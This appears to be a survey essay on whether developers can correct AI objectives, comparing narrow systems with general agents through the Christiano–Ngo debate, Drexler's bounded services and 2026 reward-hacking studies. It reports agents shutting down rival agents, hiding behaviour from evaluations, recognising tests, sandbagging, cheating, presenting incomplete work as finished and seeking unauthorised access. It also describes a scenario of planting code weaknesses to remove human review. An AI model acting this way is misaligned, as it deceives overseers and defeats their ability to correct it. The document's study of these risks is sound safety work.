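Byrnes expects the loop to go from working well to failing catastrophically "rather sharply". If agents instead get better at evading correction gradually, their first attempts will be clumsy, and developers will have a chance to learn from them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main things missing were an ambition to take full control and a tendency to see people as obstacles. An optimist could call this the kind of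 clumsy early warning that the loop needs. But Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, worries about the next step, because models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

### When revision works

Most of these arguments are compatible. LeCun, Garfinkel, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe situations where people can correct a mistake, while Russell and Byrnes describe situations where they can't. Revision works if five conditions hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for updated proxies requires versions of two of them, namely enough time to react and a machine that does not obstruct changes. The table gives a rough judgement of how three kinds of system meet the conditions.

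| Condition | Lift controller | Content feed | General agent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can see the fault | Nearly always | Often not | Mostly on tasks with checkable results |
| They can reverse the harm | Usually | Partly | Usually, so far |
| They can correct the fault faster than it does damage | Yes | Not always | Usually, so far |
| They want to correct it | Yes | Less so if engagement would fall | Usually |
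| The system does not work against correction | Yes | Yes, though publishers adapt to each change | Mostly, with exceptions in tests and training |

Some faults are easier to notice than others. A lift's wasted energy shows up on the electricity bill, but the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied passed the standard tests because those tests used the same proxy as the program. General agents add the problem of rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 tests. If each of Codex's 20 million weekly users gave it one task, the same fault would occur about 200 times a week. Developers would probably hear about it soon, which is early enough if the first few hundred cases do little harm.

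People disagree about how much of the danger comes from such rare cases. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90 percent confident that today's models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. Even if that remained true of every AI ever built, RohanS believes the chance of an existential catastrophe would be more than 10 percent because of what happens on the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same discussion, attributing most of the risk to systems that consistently have large unintended goals. If RohanS is right, ordinary testing could go well almost every time and still miss the most important faults.

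A test can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and behaved differently, and acknowledged that this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. A model could even deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A lift controller, by contrast, behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Some narrow systems have reacted to tests, such as car software that reduced emissions only during inspections, but people had programmed them to do so.

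Even an honest model can get a misleading score. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a test that measures safety by how often a model refuses to answer. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well but fail people who needed help. The test is a proxy for safety, so developers who revise a model until it passes may overoptimise for the test.

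Revising an objective may not reverse the harm it has already done. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but that did not undo any decisions people had made on the faulty version's advice. Facebook could change its ranking weights just as easily, but it couldn't restore the readers that publishers had lost. A narrow system can also do permanent harm, as when a self-driving car kills someone, but other cars of the same type can usually be taken off the road before they do the same. Revision helps least when a fault causes very large, permanent harm the first time it seriously occurs. An agent that copied itself beyond its developer's control might be an example, because the developer could no longer turn off or retrain every copy.

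Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most consequential uses of AI to spread over decades, which would leave plenty of time to correct faulty objectives. The AI Futures Project disputes this. The record so far is mixed. A new version of ChatGPT can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, but hospitals and power companies change more slowly.

Faster development also makes test results go out of date sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by well-specified tests, had become very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is right, developers have about half as long to find a model's faults before they have a more capable one.

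A developer's willingness to correct a fault depends more on its business than on whether the system is narrow or general. Among narrow systems, a lift company gains nothing from wasted electricity, but Facebook's managers hesitated to make a correction that might reduce engagement. Developers of general agents have a strong reason to stop them from breaking customers' software, but a weaker reason to remove faults that customers like, such as GPT-4o's flattery, although OpenAI did withdraw the update that caused it.

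The biggest difference between general agents and the narrow systems in the table is that general agents may be able to resist revision. A ranking model cannot represent the engineers who might change its weights, let alone plan around them. To resist, Russell's robot must know that people can switch it off and have some means of preventing it. Current agents know that people can switch them off, and they sometimes have a means of preventing it.

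ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Anthropic also saw it hide its own undesirable behaviour from an evaluation. Anthropic had designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and shutting down a rival is not the same as resisting a developer. OpenAI models came closer to resisting a developer when they reopened a communication channel that OpenAI had closed, but they were apparently trying to raise their test scores, not protect their objectives from change. METR's review of known incidents found no agent that had taken effective steps to disable its monitors. Resistance to correction is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, but it has not yet stopped an attentive developer from correcting an agent.

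### How far can a developer vouch for a model?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to argue that these conditions hold for its own models. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low".

Much like the conditions above, the report separates known misalignment from unknown misalignment, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would likely prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment inside the company, but would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if the misalignment were unknown and pervasive. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might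 change suddenly as models grow, as happened in several of Pan's much smaller systems.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

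The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not examine the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mother Jones notes that critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. That is a reason to distrust the review's favourable conclusions more than its critical ones.

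The review partly supports Reviewer 4, because the outcome that critics fear was unlikely with the models of July 2026. The reviewers found that these models were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe if their objectives were wrong. But Reviewer 4's method was to test an objective until the system performs safely, and the reviewers did not find that Anthropic had shown its models' objectives to be safe. Assurance based on a general model's limited capability lasts only until the developer trains a stronger one, whereas a lift remains limited for as long as it has the hardware that restricts its speed.

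The margin may already be shrinking. In November, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low in that area too, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

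## Could narrow systems alone cause a catastrophe by pursuing what is easy to measure?

Russell's coffee robot is a single machine that resists correction, but the first half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable goals and gradually lose the ability to change course. Christiano thought AI would probably not go wrong through a sudden takeover by one powerful, malicious system. Some readers took the essay to mean that narrow systems could cause a catastrophe without any general agent, which would be a serious problem for Reviewer 4's view, but Christiano later said he had not meant that.

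### A slow catastrophe

Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion much more than it improves advice. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and AI would strengthen that tendency.

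| Who relies on AI | What the AI improves | What Christiano expects this to mean eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors who want to change the world | Their impression of having an effect | Advisers who deceive them about their effect |
| Police | Complaints and people's reported sense of security | Hiding failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens |
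| Legislators | The appearance of solving problems | Undermining people's ability to see the problems |

At first, people would notice the failures, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses, much as Facebook's engineers changed the value of an angry reaction. But Christiano expects the whole system to become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it. They would then have to find repairs by trial and error too, judging them by some other easy measure. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

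The essay describes what might happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Christiano did not offer it as a forecast, and in a later discussion he said researchers would most likely succeed. The essay contains no data.

### Did Christiano mean narrow systems?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed this scenario in an essay about dangers that don't depend on autonomous, general AI. He read the scenario as a claim about narrow systems and competitive pressure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* also summarises it as a story about "special-purpose AI".

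Ngo doubted that narrow systems could do what Christiano described. A company could hardly train one to get away with extortion, for example, because the arrest that shows a method was a bad idea may come months later. A police system that hid its failures would have to stop surveys and academic studies from revealing them, and overcome the objections of the people in charge. Ngo thought this would take reasoning about as general as a human's. But people can learn a new task from a few examples and follow vague instructions, so a system with such general abilities should also be easier to train on vague goals. If it still pursued the wrong goal by deceiving people, that would be the familiar worry about general agents, not a separate one about measurement.

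Christiano replied that he hadn't said anything about narrowness or agency, and that both were mostly separate from whether a system pursues something measurable. He had in mind systems that understand the world in detail. He said the trial and error was done by developers, who don't understand what happens inside a model and can only try several and keep the ones that score well. Ngo then added a note that he no longer fully endorsed this part of his essay, and he deleted that part from the copy on another forum.

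The calm tone of *What failure looks like* also misled readers about military force. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman complained that a Vox article had taken it to describe a world without robot armies. He pointed out that AI systems in this scenario would end up controlling or creating military force that humanity could not overcome. Narrow systems such as a feed or a hospital score are nowhere near able to do that.

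### Do organisations with measurable goals win?

Several of Ngo's objections don't depend on the systems being narrow. One is that new technology usually does more good than harm, and AI tools should make people better at steering society. Google optimises its search engine mainly for things it can measure, yet search has given people much better access to information. Ngo expected similar benefits from automatic translation, scientific tools and better analysis of economic data.

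Christiano agreed about the benefits but worried that people's share of control could shrink even as everyone became richer. He argued that human reasoning is now almost the only thing that deliberately steers the future, and that AI systems will compete with it. Ngo answered that someone could have written the same about human muscles and machines a few centuries ago. Christiano thought the cases differed because physical power serves one long-term goal as well as another, while automated reasoning might be easier to apply to some goals than to others.

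Christiano also argued that organisations with measurable goals pursue them more successfully, and so gain control of more of the world's resources. Ngo replied that this holds only where success depends on people who look at metrics rather than on real results. For example, he said, a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises sustainable growth. He added that most institutions hardly optimise anything: politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP, and the largest technology companies have enough cash to survive without cutting every corner. Christiano answered that long-term survival and profit are measurable too, and that firms achieve them by pursuing shorter-term measures that contribute to them.

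Ngo seems right that an organisation faces consequences for pursuing a measure that harms the organisation itself. Facebook stopped maximising clicks and later stopped maximising time spent, the second change at least partly because it feared losing users. But similar consequences don't follow automatically when the harm falls on other people. Zuckerberg could limit a correction to the feed because it might reduce engagement, and Facebook did not go bankrupt as a result. Regulators can impose consequences, as Ngo expects them to, but they need evidence of harm first, and the evidence on feeds is still mixed.

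### Would a goal learned on short tasks extend to long ones?

Developers can't wait decades for the result of each training run, so a system that plans over decades would have to apply what it learned on shorter tasks. Christiano thought this could happen in several ways. A system that plans for 100 days by gathering money and influence on the first day and then planning for the other 99 could plan for 10,000 days in the same way. It might string short predictions together into long ones. Or it might already have learned to combine hours into days and days into weeks, and continue to months and years. Christiano noted that training on everything from one second to one month already spans about six powers of ten, and that extending it to two years adds only about one more. If the system had learned to pursue a measurable goal, such as fewer reported crimes, it might also pursue that goal over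 these longer periods.

Ngo replied that making a task longer often changes what it requires. A system can increase someone's knowledge over ten minutes by telling them things, but over a year it might have to do original research. Practice at the short task therefore doesn't determine what the system will aim for in the long one. Ngo expected developers to train systems to follow many kinds of instructions, and he expected that habit to carry over to longer tasks. Christiano thought such a system might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. It would behave differently from a system that follows instructions only when it could make bad work look good.

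Ngo also pointed out that developers need a cheap measurement for training, because they use it so many times, but can afford much more expensive checks on a finished system. Another participant suggested that the checks might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Suppose a developer trains a policing system on weekly crime reports and later pays for an independent survey of victims. Training never rewarded the system for fooling the survey, so a good result there probably means that it has reduced crime. Christiano expected the gap to be smaller, because developers would look for training methods that also produce good results on the expensive checks. He considered 10,000 past examples of year-long plans a realistic amount of training data.

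This disagreement is about facts, and there is now some evidence for each side. General models follow loose instructions well, as Ngo expected. But o3 kept planning to cheat when METR told it not to, and the models Greenblatt used often presented incomplete work as finished, which is closer to seeking a high rating than to following instructions. Those tasks took hours or days, so they show little about plans that last for years. Christiano was quite uncertain. He would tell pessimists that the chance of a helpful generalisation, if people really tried, was at least 25 or 50 percent, and would tell optimists that it was at most 50 or 75 percent.

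### Could people replace faulty systems later?

Ngo asked why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace faulty systems with better ones. Christiano gave two main reasons. The research might be too hard or badly directed, and there might be little time for it, since large-scale investment might not begin until 5 to 10 years before AI-driven growth became overwhelming. When people finally tried to replace the systems, they might fail. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that in the most likely scenarios, very few humans understand the most important domains. People in that position might not know which systems to replace or what to replace them with.

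Another commenter sharpened Ngo's objection, arguing that economic dependence on AI would stop people from giving up AI but would not force them to keep faulty AI. Banning social media would be very hard, for example, but YouTube changed its recommender from maximising clicks to learning from users' feedback. The commenter concluded that poor measures threaten humanity's survival only if the systems pursuing them also seek power and resist replacement.

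Christiano largely agreed. He considered the catastrophic versions of his scenario a form of power-seeking by misaligned systems, and thought power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Without power-seeking, AI that pursues poor measures might fail to help with hard problems such as improving government. He compared that to the failures of an education system, which waste opportunities but don't threaten human survival.

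A ranking model can't resist being replaced, but it could still be hard to replace. Countries have struggled to give up fossil fuels despite clear harm because so much else depends on them. A narrow system that earned a lot of money and did gradual damage could persist for the same reason. The harm could be very large, though it is harder to see how such a system would destroy most of what people value while people remained able to stop it.

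### Does a news feed steer anything?

Christiano said that if "agent" covers everything that steers the future, he was talking about agents and was not concerned about other systems. Ngo raised Facebook's news feed, which he thought steered the future weakly towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano answered that the feed would be steering only if it chose posts for their long-term effect on polarisation. As it was, he thought it steered the world towards polarisation in roughly the sense that a toaster steers it towards toast.

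Christiano focused on what would happen as the technology improved. A toaster that gets better at toasting doesn't get better at directing history. Similarly, a feed that predicts clicks more accurately won't necessarily polarise people more, because the polarisation is a side effect. Christiano thought A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that scores best, came much closer to directing history. If the company measured the effects across more users and over longer periods, the tests would push the world towards whatever it was measuring.

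By that standard, Facebook's ranking model steered almost nothing on its own, though the model and the engineers who tuned it together steered a little. Ngo and Christiano used "steer" differently, but they did not disagree about how the feed works or what it does to readers. Christiano said he had no real view on the definition.

### Drexler's bounded services

Developers might avoid much of the problem by not building general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could still perform practically any task. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems has general intelligence as a whole. Each system provides a service, and one of the services is developing new ones. If no existing service can design a bridge, people use the development services to make one that can. AI would still speed up AI research, but as a set of tools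 within a research process rather than as an agent that rewrites itself.

One of Drexler's examples is an AI translator. It would benefit from broad knowledge of the world and might become far better than any person, but its job ends when it has produced the text. Drexler also argued that strong optimisation can make such a service safer. If developers penalise side effects and the use of computing power, optimising the service harder gives it less reason to do anything beyond the task. This reverses the usual lesson about overoptimisation, but it works only for the side effects that developers include, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about those they leave out.

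After several conversations with Drexler, Ngo (2019) called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* but was sceptical about many of the conclusions. One standard objection is that competition favours agents. A business owner with a hundred services still has to decide what to do with them, while a rival with an agent can tell it to make money and leave it to work. A commenter on Drexler's proposal argued that such an agent would be enormously valuable to its owner, even if services could do all the productive work in the economy.

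Drexler argued that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for a decision a board makes once a year, but less so for the thousands of small choices in a software project, where waiting for a person takes up much of the time. But he accepted that competition might favour AI advisers that produce "perversely appealing messages", which is close to Christiano's worry about persuasion.

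Bounded services could also interact in ways nobody designed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators introduced new rules, but in August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds again diverged from the value of their holdings. Each program had a narrow task, and testing one alone would not have revealed how they would behave together, but the markets recovered quickly.

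The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more dangerous possibility, that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would pass tests because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano argued that this could happen inside one computer or across an economy of interacting systems, as long as engineers keep whatever performs well. He thought that building a system from separate parts might help people understand it and so prevent such behaviour, but that if the behaviour appeared anyway, a complicated economy would give it more opportunities to spread. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

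### Shah's preference for task-specific systems

Rohin Shah shares some of Drexler's doubts about the standard picture. In a discussion of the newsletter that covered the 2020 paper, Shah said that an expected utility maximiser is not a great model of the AI systems that developers will build by default. He described the goal of alignment research as building a system that reliably does a fuzzy but fairly well-specified task as people intended, at a superhuman level. People could not leave the whole future to such a system, but it would remove what Shah considers the central danger, an AI that works against its users.

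Shah's view is closer to Reviewer 4's than most safety researchers' views are, because the developer has to convey a task rather than the whole of human values. But Shah treats reliability at superhuman ability as an unsolved research problem, while the reviewer treated reliability as a normal result of engineering.

In another online discussion, about whether specifying a reward for one task and for a general system are different problems, Shah said he would be "advocating really hard" for task-specific systems if developers could build them for arbitrary tasks and only very general systems were dangerous. One reply was that some tasks are already general, such as protecting humanity from other people's unaligned AI. Another used the example of answering an Amazon customer's question correctly. If the customer's problem comes from a bug on the website, the system will do better if it understands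 the site's code. A company that keeps improving its customer service system therefore has a reason to make it a competent programmer too.

### What has the spread of general agents settled?

Drexler's report has a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". The millions of people who now use Codex every week show that customers disagree. Four years after the report, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that a general system would have to be more complex. He also thought developers would probably build general agents, although he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful, unitary agents were more valuable or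 safer.

The popularity of general agents shows that developers found general models a convenient way to provide many services. It does not show that separate services would have failed, or that Drexler was wrong about safety. Part of his model also remains in the new products. A company can confine a general model to translation, and ChatGPT's dots need the user's confirmation before they pay for anything. Such a translator is a bounded service in Drexler's sense, but whether it counts as narrow depends on the definition. Its developer did not train it for one task, so it may have abilities and habits that nobody checks when testing its translations.

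Shah's first condition has lost much of its practical importance, because developers have not waited to find out whether task-specific systems could do everything. Ngo's factual disagreements with Christiano remain open. Nobody yet knows how goals learned over days extend to years, or how far competition will push institutions towards poor measures, and nobody has yet had to replace AI systems that run large parts of an economy.

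The narrow systems in use before general agents spread did real harm, but nothing close to a catastrophe, in the sense of losing a large part of what people value. A catastrophe caused by narrow systems alone is also less likely now, because general agents increasingly do the work that would have gone to collections of narrow tools. The two halves of Christiano's essay can overlap, as they did when OpenAI models attacked outside organisations in July, seeking access that nobody had given them, apparently to raise a test score. Christiano wrote in 2019 that there is no clean line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing the proxy.

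## Do findings carry over from narrow systems to general agents, and back?

The choice between studying narrow systems and general agents matters less if findings carry over between them. If lessons from an agent that steers a game boat in circles around a lagoon also apply to a coding agent, researchers can work with cheap, simple systems and learn about both. Otherwise, years of work on narrow systems might help very little with general agents. Some findings have carried over well and others have not.

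### Two ways to predict future systems

In *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt (2022), who worked with Pan on the traffic controllers, compares two approaches that safety researchers take. The Engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. The Philosophy approach reasons about very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments, such as the paperclip machine, that would be implausible for any current system.

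Engineers and philosophers both expect misaligned objectives to become a bigger problem, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommender and philosophers because of general arguments like those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They disagree more about which problems will last. A philosopher might expect more training data to fix a self-driving car's trouble with unfamiliar conditions, and worry instead about situations where people cannot supply data even in principle.

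Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side but came to think that machine learning researchers badly underrate thought experiments. His main reason is emergence. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another essay in the series, defines emergence as qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale. A small example is the car that learned to block a ramp once its network was large enough. If such changes are common, anyone who only extends current trends will miss some important failures.

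Imagining a perfect optimiser can suggest failures that no current system has. But in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt concedes that thought experiments tend to get the details wrong. Early ones imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, whereas Steinhardt expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. *Anchor Weights for ML* roughly weights each source of predictions by how much to rely on it. Out of 10.7 points, current machine learning gets 4, complex systems get 3, thought experiments get 2, and comparisons with humans get 0.3. These are personal judgements, and Steinhardt adds that the right weights depend on the question.

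Steinhardt disagrees with the philosophers most about how far to trust experiments on current systems. He thinks well-chosen experiments can teach us a lot about future systems. Adversarial examples support this view. These are inputs, such as photographs, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a neural network misclassifies them. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and they still caused errors in the networks of 2022, despite large changes in training methods.

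Biology has a similar precedent. A group of biologists chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could explain complex organisms. Many of the findings also held for humans. A sceptic can reply that those biologists knew what to look for because they already knew a lot about humans. An alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two. That was a good reply in 2022, but it is weaker now because researchers can test their conclusions on general agents, though not on agents much more capable than today's.

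A commenter on *More Is Different for AI* thought that the safety community was not really doing engineering, because it treated every safety problem as a possible machine learning research problem. The commenter thought engineering should draw on many disciplines. The lift controller illustrates this, since its safety depends partly on separate hardware that limits the lift's speed.

### Starting from agents that know about their training

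Some problems cannot appear in a narrow system. A general agent may learn that people are training it, what they check, and how they would respond if they found a fault, which researchers call situational awareness. Without this knowledge, an agent with the wrong goal tends to misbehave openly, so people can penalise it, but a situationally aware one can behave well wherever it expects a check. A method that works on a traffic controller might therefore fail on such an agent, and experiments on traffic controllers could not reveal the reason.

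Some researchers conclude that the most valuable work is detailed reasoning about how each proposed method would scale to very capable agents. They expect the field to solve many of the simpler problems anyway while building better products.

Others dispute both points. Goals that generalise badly already occur in small experiments and in products, so researchers can study how they go wrong, which they could not do for high levels of situational awareness in 2022. One critic compared the position to that of physicists before the first controlled nuclear reaction, who understood chain reactions well enough in theory but still needed control rods and a way to measure how close the pile was to running away. Another critic doubted that companies would adopt even simple solutions by default, because in 2017 researchers had published a way to learn rewards from human preferences, and five years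 later few leading systems used it. The method became standard soon afterwards, once OpenAI had used it for ChatGPT, so commercial pressure does seem to spread some solutions, though not always quickly.

Events have partly supported both sides. Anthropic's models now sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, much as people who reasoned about general agents had predicted. But Anthropic could learn how often this happens only by testing real models, not by reasoning alone.

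One can also argue from present failures to future ones with few thought experiments. The CoastRunners agent learned to steer a boat by trial and error, while the first version of ChatGPT wrote text, but neither failed simply for lack of skill. Racing normally is easier than finding the exact loop that scores most, and ChatGPT could often give a good answer if the user reworded the question. The designers also didn't foresee the particular faults in either system. If such different systems failed in these same ways, the next kind of system probably will too, and its faults should become harder to detect and more harmful as it becomes more capable.

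This is reasonable, but it generalises from two cases that people noticed because they went wrong. Its prediction that more capable systems will be better at exploiting their rewards also fits poorly with the low rates of cheating that Gray Swan found in some of the strongest models of late 2026. One possible explanation, already part of the argument, is that misaligned systems are usually less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to fix them.

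### The house of cards

In about 2015, the roboticist Anca Dragan worried about a robot that someone sends to clean a room containing a beautifully built house of cards. Nothing in the robot's instructions rules out clearing the cards away. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave while working on safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) explains why this no longer worries her much. Given a description of the scene, Google's language model Gemini can identify the house of cards as something the person probably cares about.

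Anyone reasoning from the robots of 2015 would have expected common sense to be a central difficulty in specifying objectives, but language models learned a great deal of it from text, without anyone writing it into an objective. This is probably the clearest case of a lesson from narrow systems not carrying over.

Dragan now worries that developers train models to satisfy a reward model rather than to pursue what the models know people want. In one of her examples, engineers approve a model's code changes when the code looks efficient and passes its tests, because they can't see the subtle faults that will appear later. The reward model therefore learns to reward changes that get deployed. The developers then let the coding model run experiments and don't review each change. The best way to get many changes deployed might be to plant a weakness in the company's code that removes human review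 for good.

Dragan agrees with the common objection that a model clever enough to do this would also know that nobody wants it. o3 later fitted her description when it planned to cheat and then told METR that its plan went against the user's intention. She thinks this knowledge makes things worse in one respect, because a model that expects people to object has a reason to hide what it is doing. People could notice and correct a model that sincerely believed they wanted endless code changes, since it would have no reason to hide them.

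One remedy is to ask the model what people want and use its answers as the objective. Dragan considers this promising, but the models of 2024 were too inconsistent. She described asking one whether it would only make people think they were happy if really improving their lives was very hard and costly. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, it said no because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked for only a yes or no, it said yes. Newer models may be more consistent, but a developer would need to check this before training on their answers.

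Other worries from robotics did carry over. A reward learned from feedback may contain no information about something that never appeared in training. It can also go wrong when a little of something is good and a lot is bad. For example, a little persuasion may help a tutor guide a student, so raters approve of it. The reward model then never learns that heavy persuasion is harmful. The imaginary recommender's proxy went wrong in a similar way.

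Dragan also said the danger becomes serious once models can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training. Until then, she thinks "we're okay". By that standard, a narrow system that stays in familiar conditions would mostly be okay.

### The boat race with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, 2026) tested directly whether old results carry over. They converted the nine small environments of the 2017 *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and had language models play them. In five environments, the reward the agent can observe differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

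In the boat race, the hidden score measures progress around the track. In the supervisor task, the observed reward deducts points for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score deducts them every time. In the tomato task, the agent should water plants but can use a bucket that makes them all look watered. The first four rows of the table show models that had no training on these tasks, and the last two show a smaller model after reinforcement learning on the observed reward.

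| Model and task | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, tomatoes | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, boat race | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training, supervisor | about 40 | about 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training, boat race | about 22 | about 0 |

In one boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile, wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, and continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed around the track. The prompts did not describe the goal, the rewards or the safety rules, so GPT-5-mini may just have been confused. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, a large improvement but still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored with no description of the task.

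The results after training are better evidence. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models scored close to the minimum on both measures, with no comparable gap between them, so reinforcement learning produced the gap. It appeared in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, although Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the largest runs on these two tasks early because of the cost. They tried rewarding individual steps instead of whole runs, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and encouraging random variation. None of these solved the problem, though the exploration prompt delayed it.

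The old failure did carry over to language models, but with a different cause. Çağatan and Zhao explain that a conventional agent has too little experience to find the right behaviour. A language model understands the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward at once, and training reinforces that habit before the model has tried anything else. A remedy for inexperience might therefore do little for a language model.

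The boat race also illustrates a fault that more training can't be expected to fix. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 points of observed reward by completing laps, and the trained models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth. Because the two rewards are so close, which behavior a model adopts depends on the habits and knowledge it starts with.

A model can also get a good score by accident, which would mislead an engineer who looked only at the score. One task tests whether an agent will let people switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did extremely well, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

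Çağatan and Zhao say an important next step is to test coding agents and agents that use tools. Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect differences there, arguing that reward hacking in large models is a qualitatively new problem because the models work in open-ended settings and can reason about how people evaluate them. An agent in a grid has very little to reason about. But METR and Thaman had already found coding agents exploiting tests, so the basic failure occurs in both settings.

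### Does learning to cheat at one task change other behaviour?

A traffic controller that learns to block a ramp cannot start lying to people, because it only drives. A general model that makes the same kind of mistake might learn to behave badly in other ways too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this happened in models that had learned to reward hack. If it happens often, a flaw in one narrow training task could affect everything the model does.

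*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication. The researchers built a simple open-source environment that encourages reward hacking, trained models in it four or five separate times per condition, and gave them a range of misalignment tests. Misaligned behaviour increased when the researchers took no precautions. Inoculation prompting, in which the instructions permit the exploit during training, reduced the effect, as did training in environments that were robust against exploits.

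The researchers also tried to give the model a more tolerant view of reward hacking by first training it on artificial documents. Tests of its behaviour suggested that it had adopted the intended belief, but learning to hack still made it more misaligned. Even before any hacking, the documents made it somewhat worse, mainly on a test of whether it would disrupt a monitor. A test of what a model seems to believe may therefore fail to predict how it will respond to further training.

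Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, measured whether cheating spreads to other kinds of cheating. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments it could exploit. They then gave it new programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by writing code for those particular tests. Its hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on one set of these problems, but only slightly on another.

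They also used School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 collection of short tasks that each state a flawed grading method. One task asks for a thank-you note and says it will be graded by counting phrases such as "grateful". The model often exploited these flaws before training on code, and the training raised the rate only slightly. Cheating at programming therefore spread easily to one kind of new programming problem, but not much to another kind or to writing.

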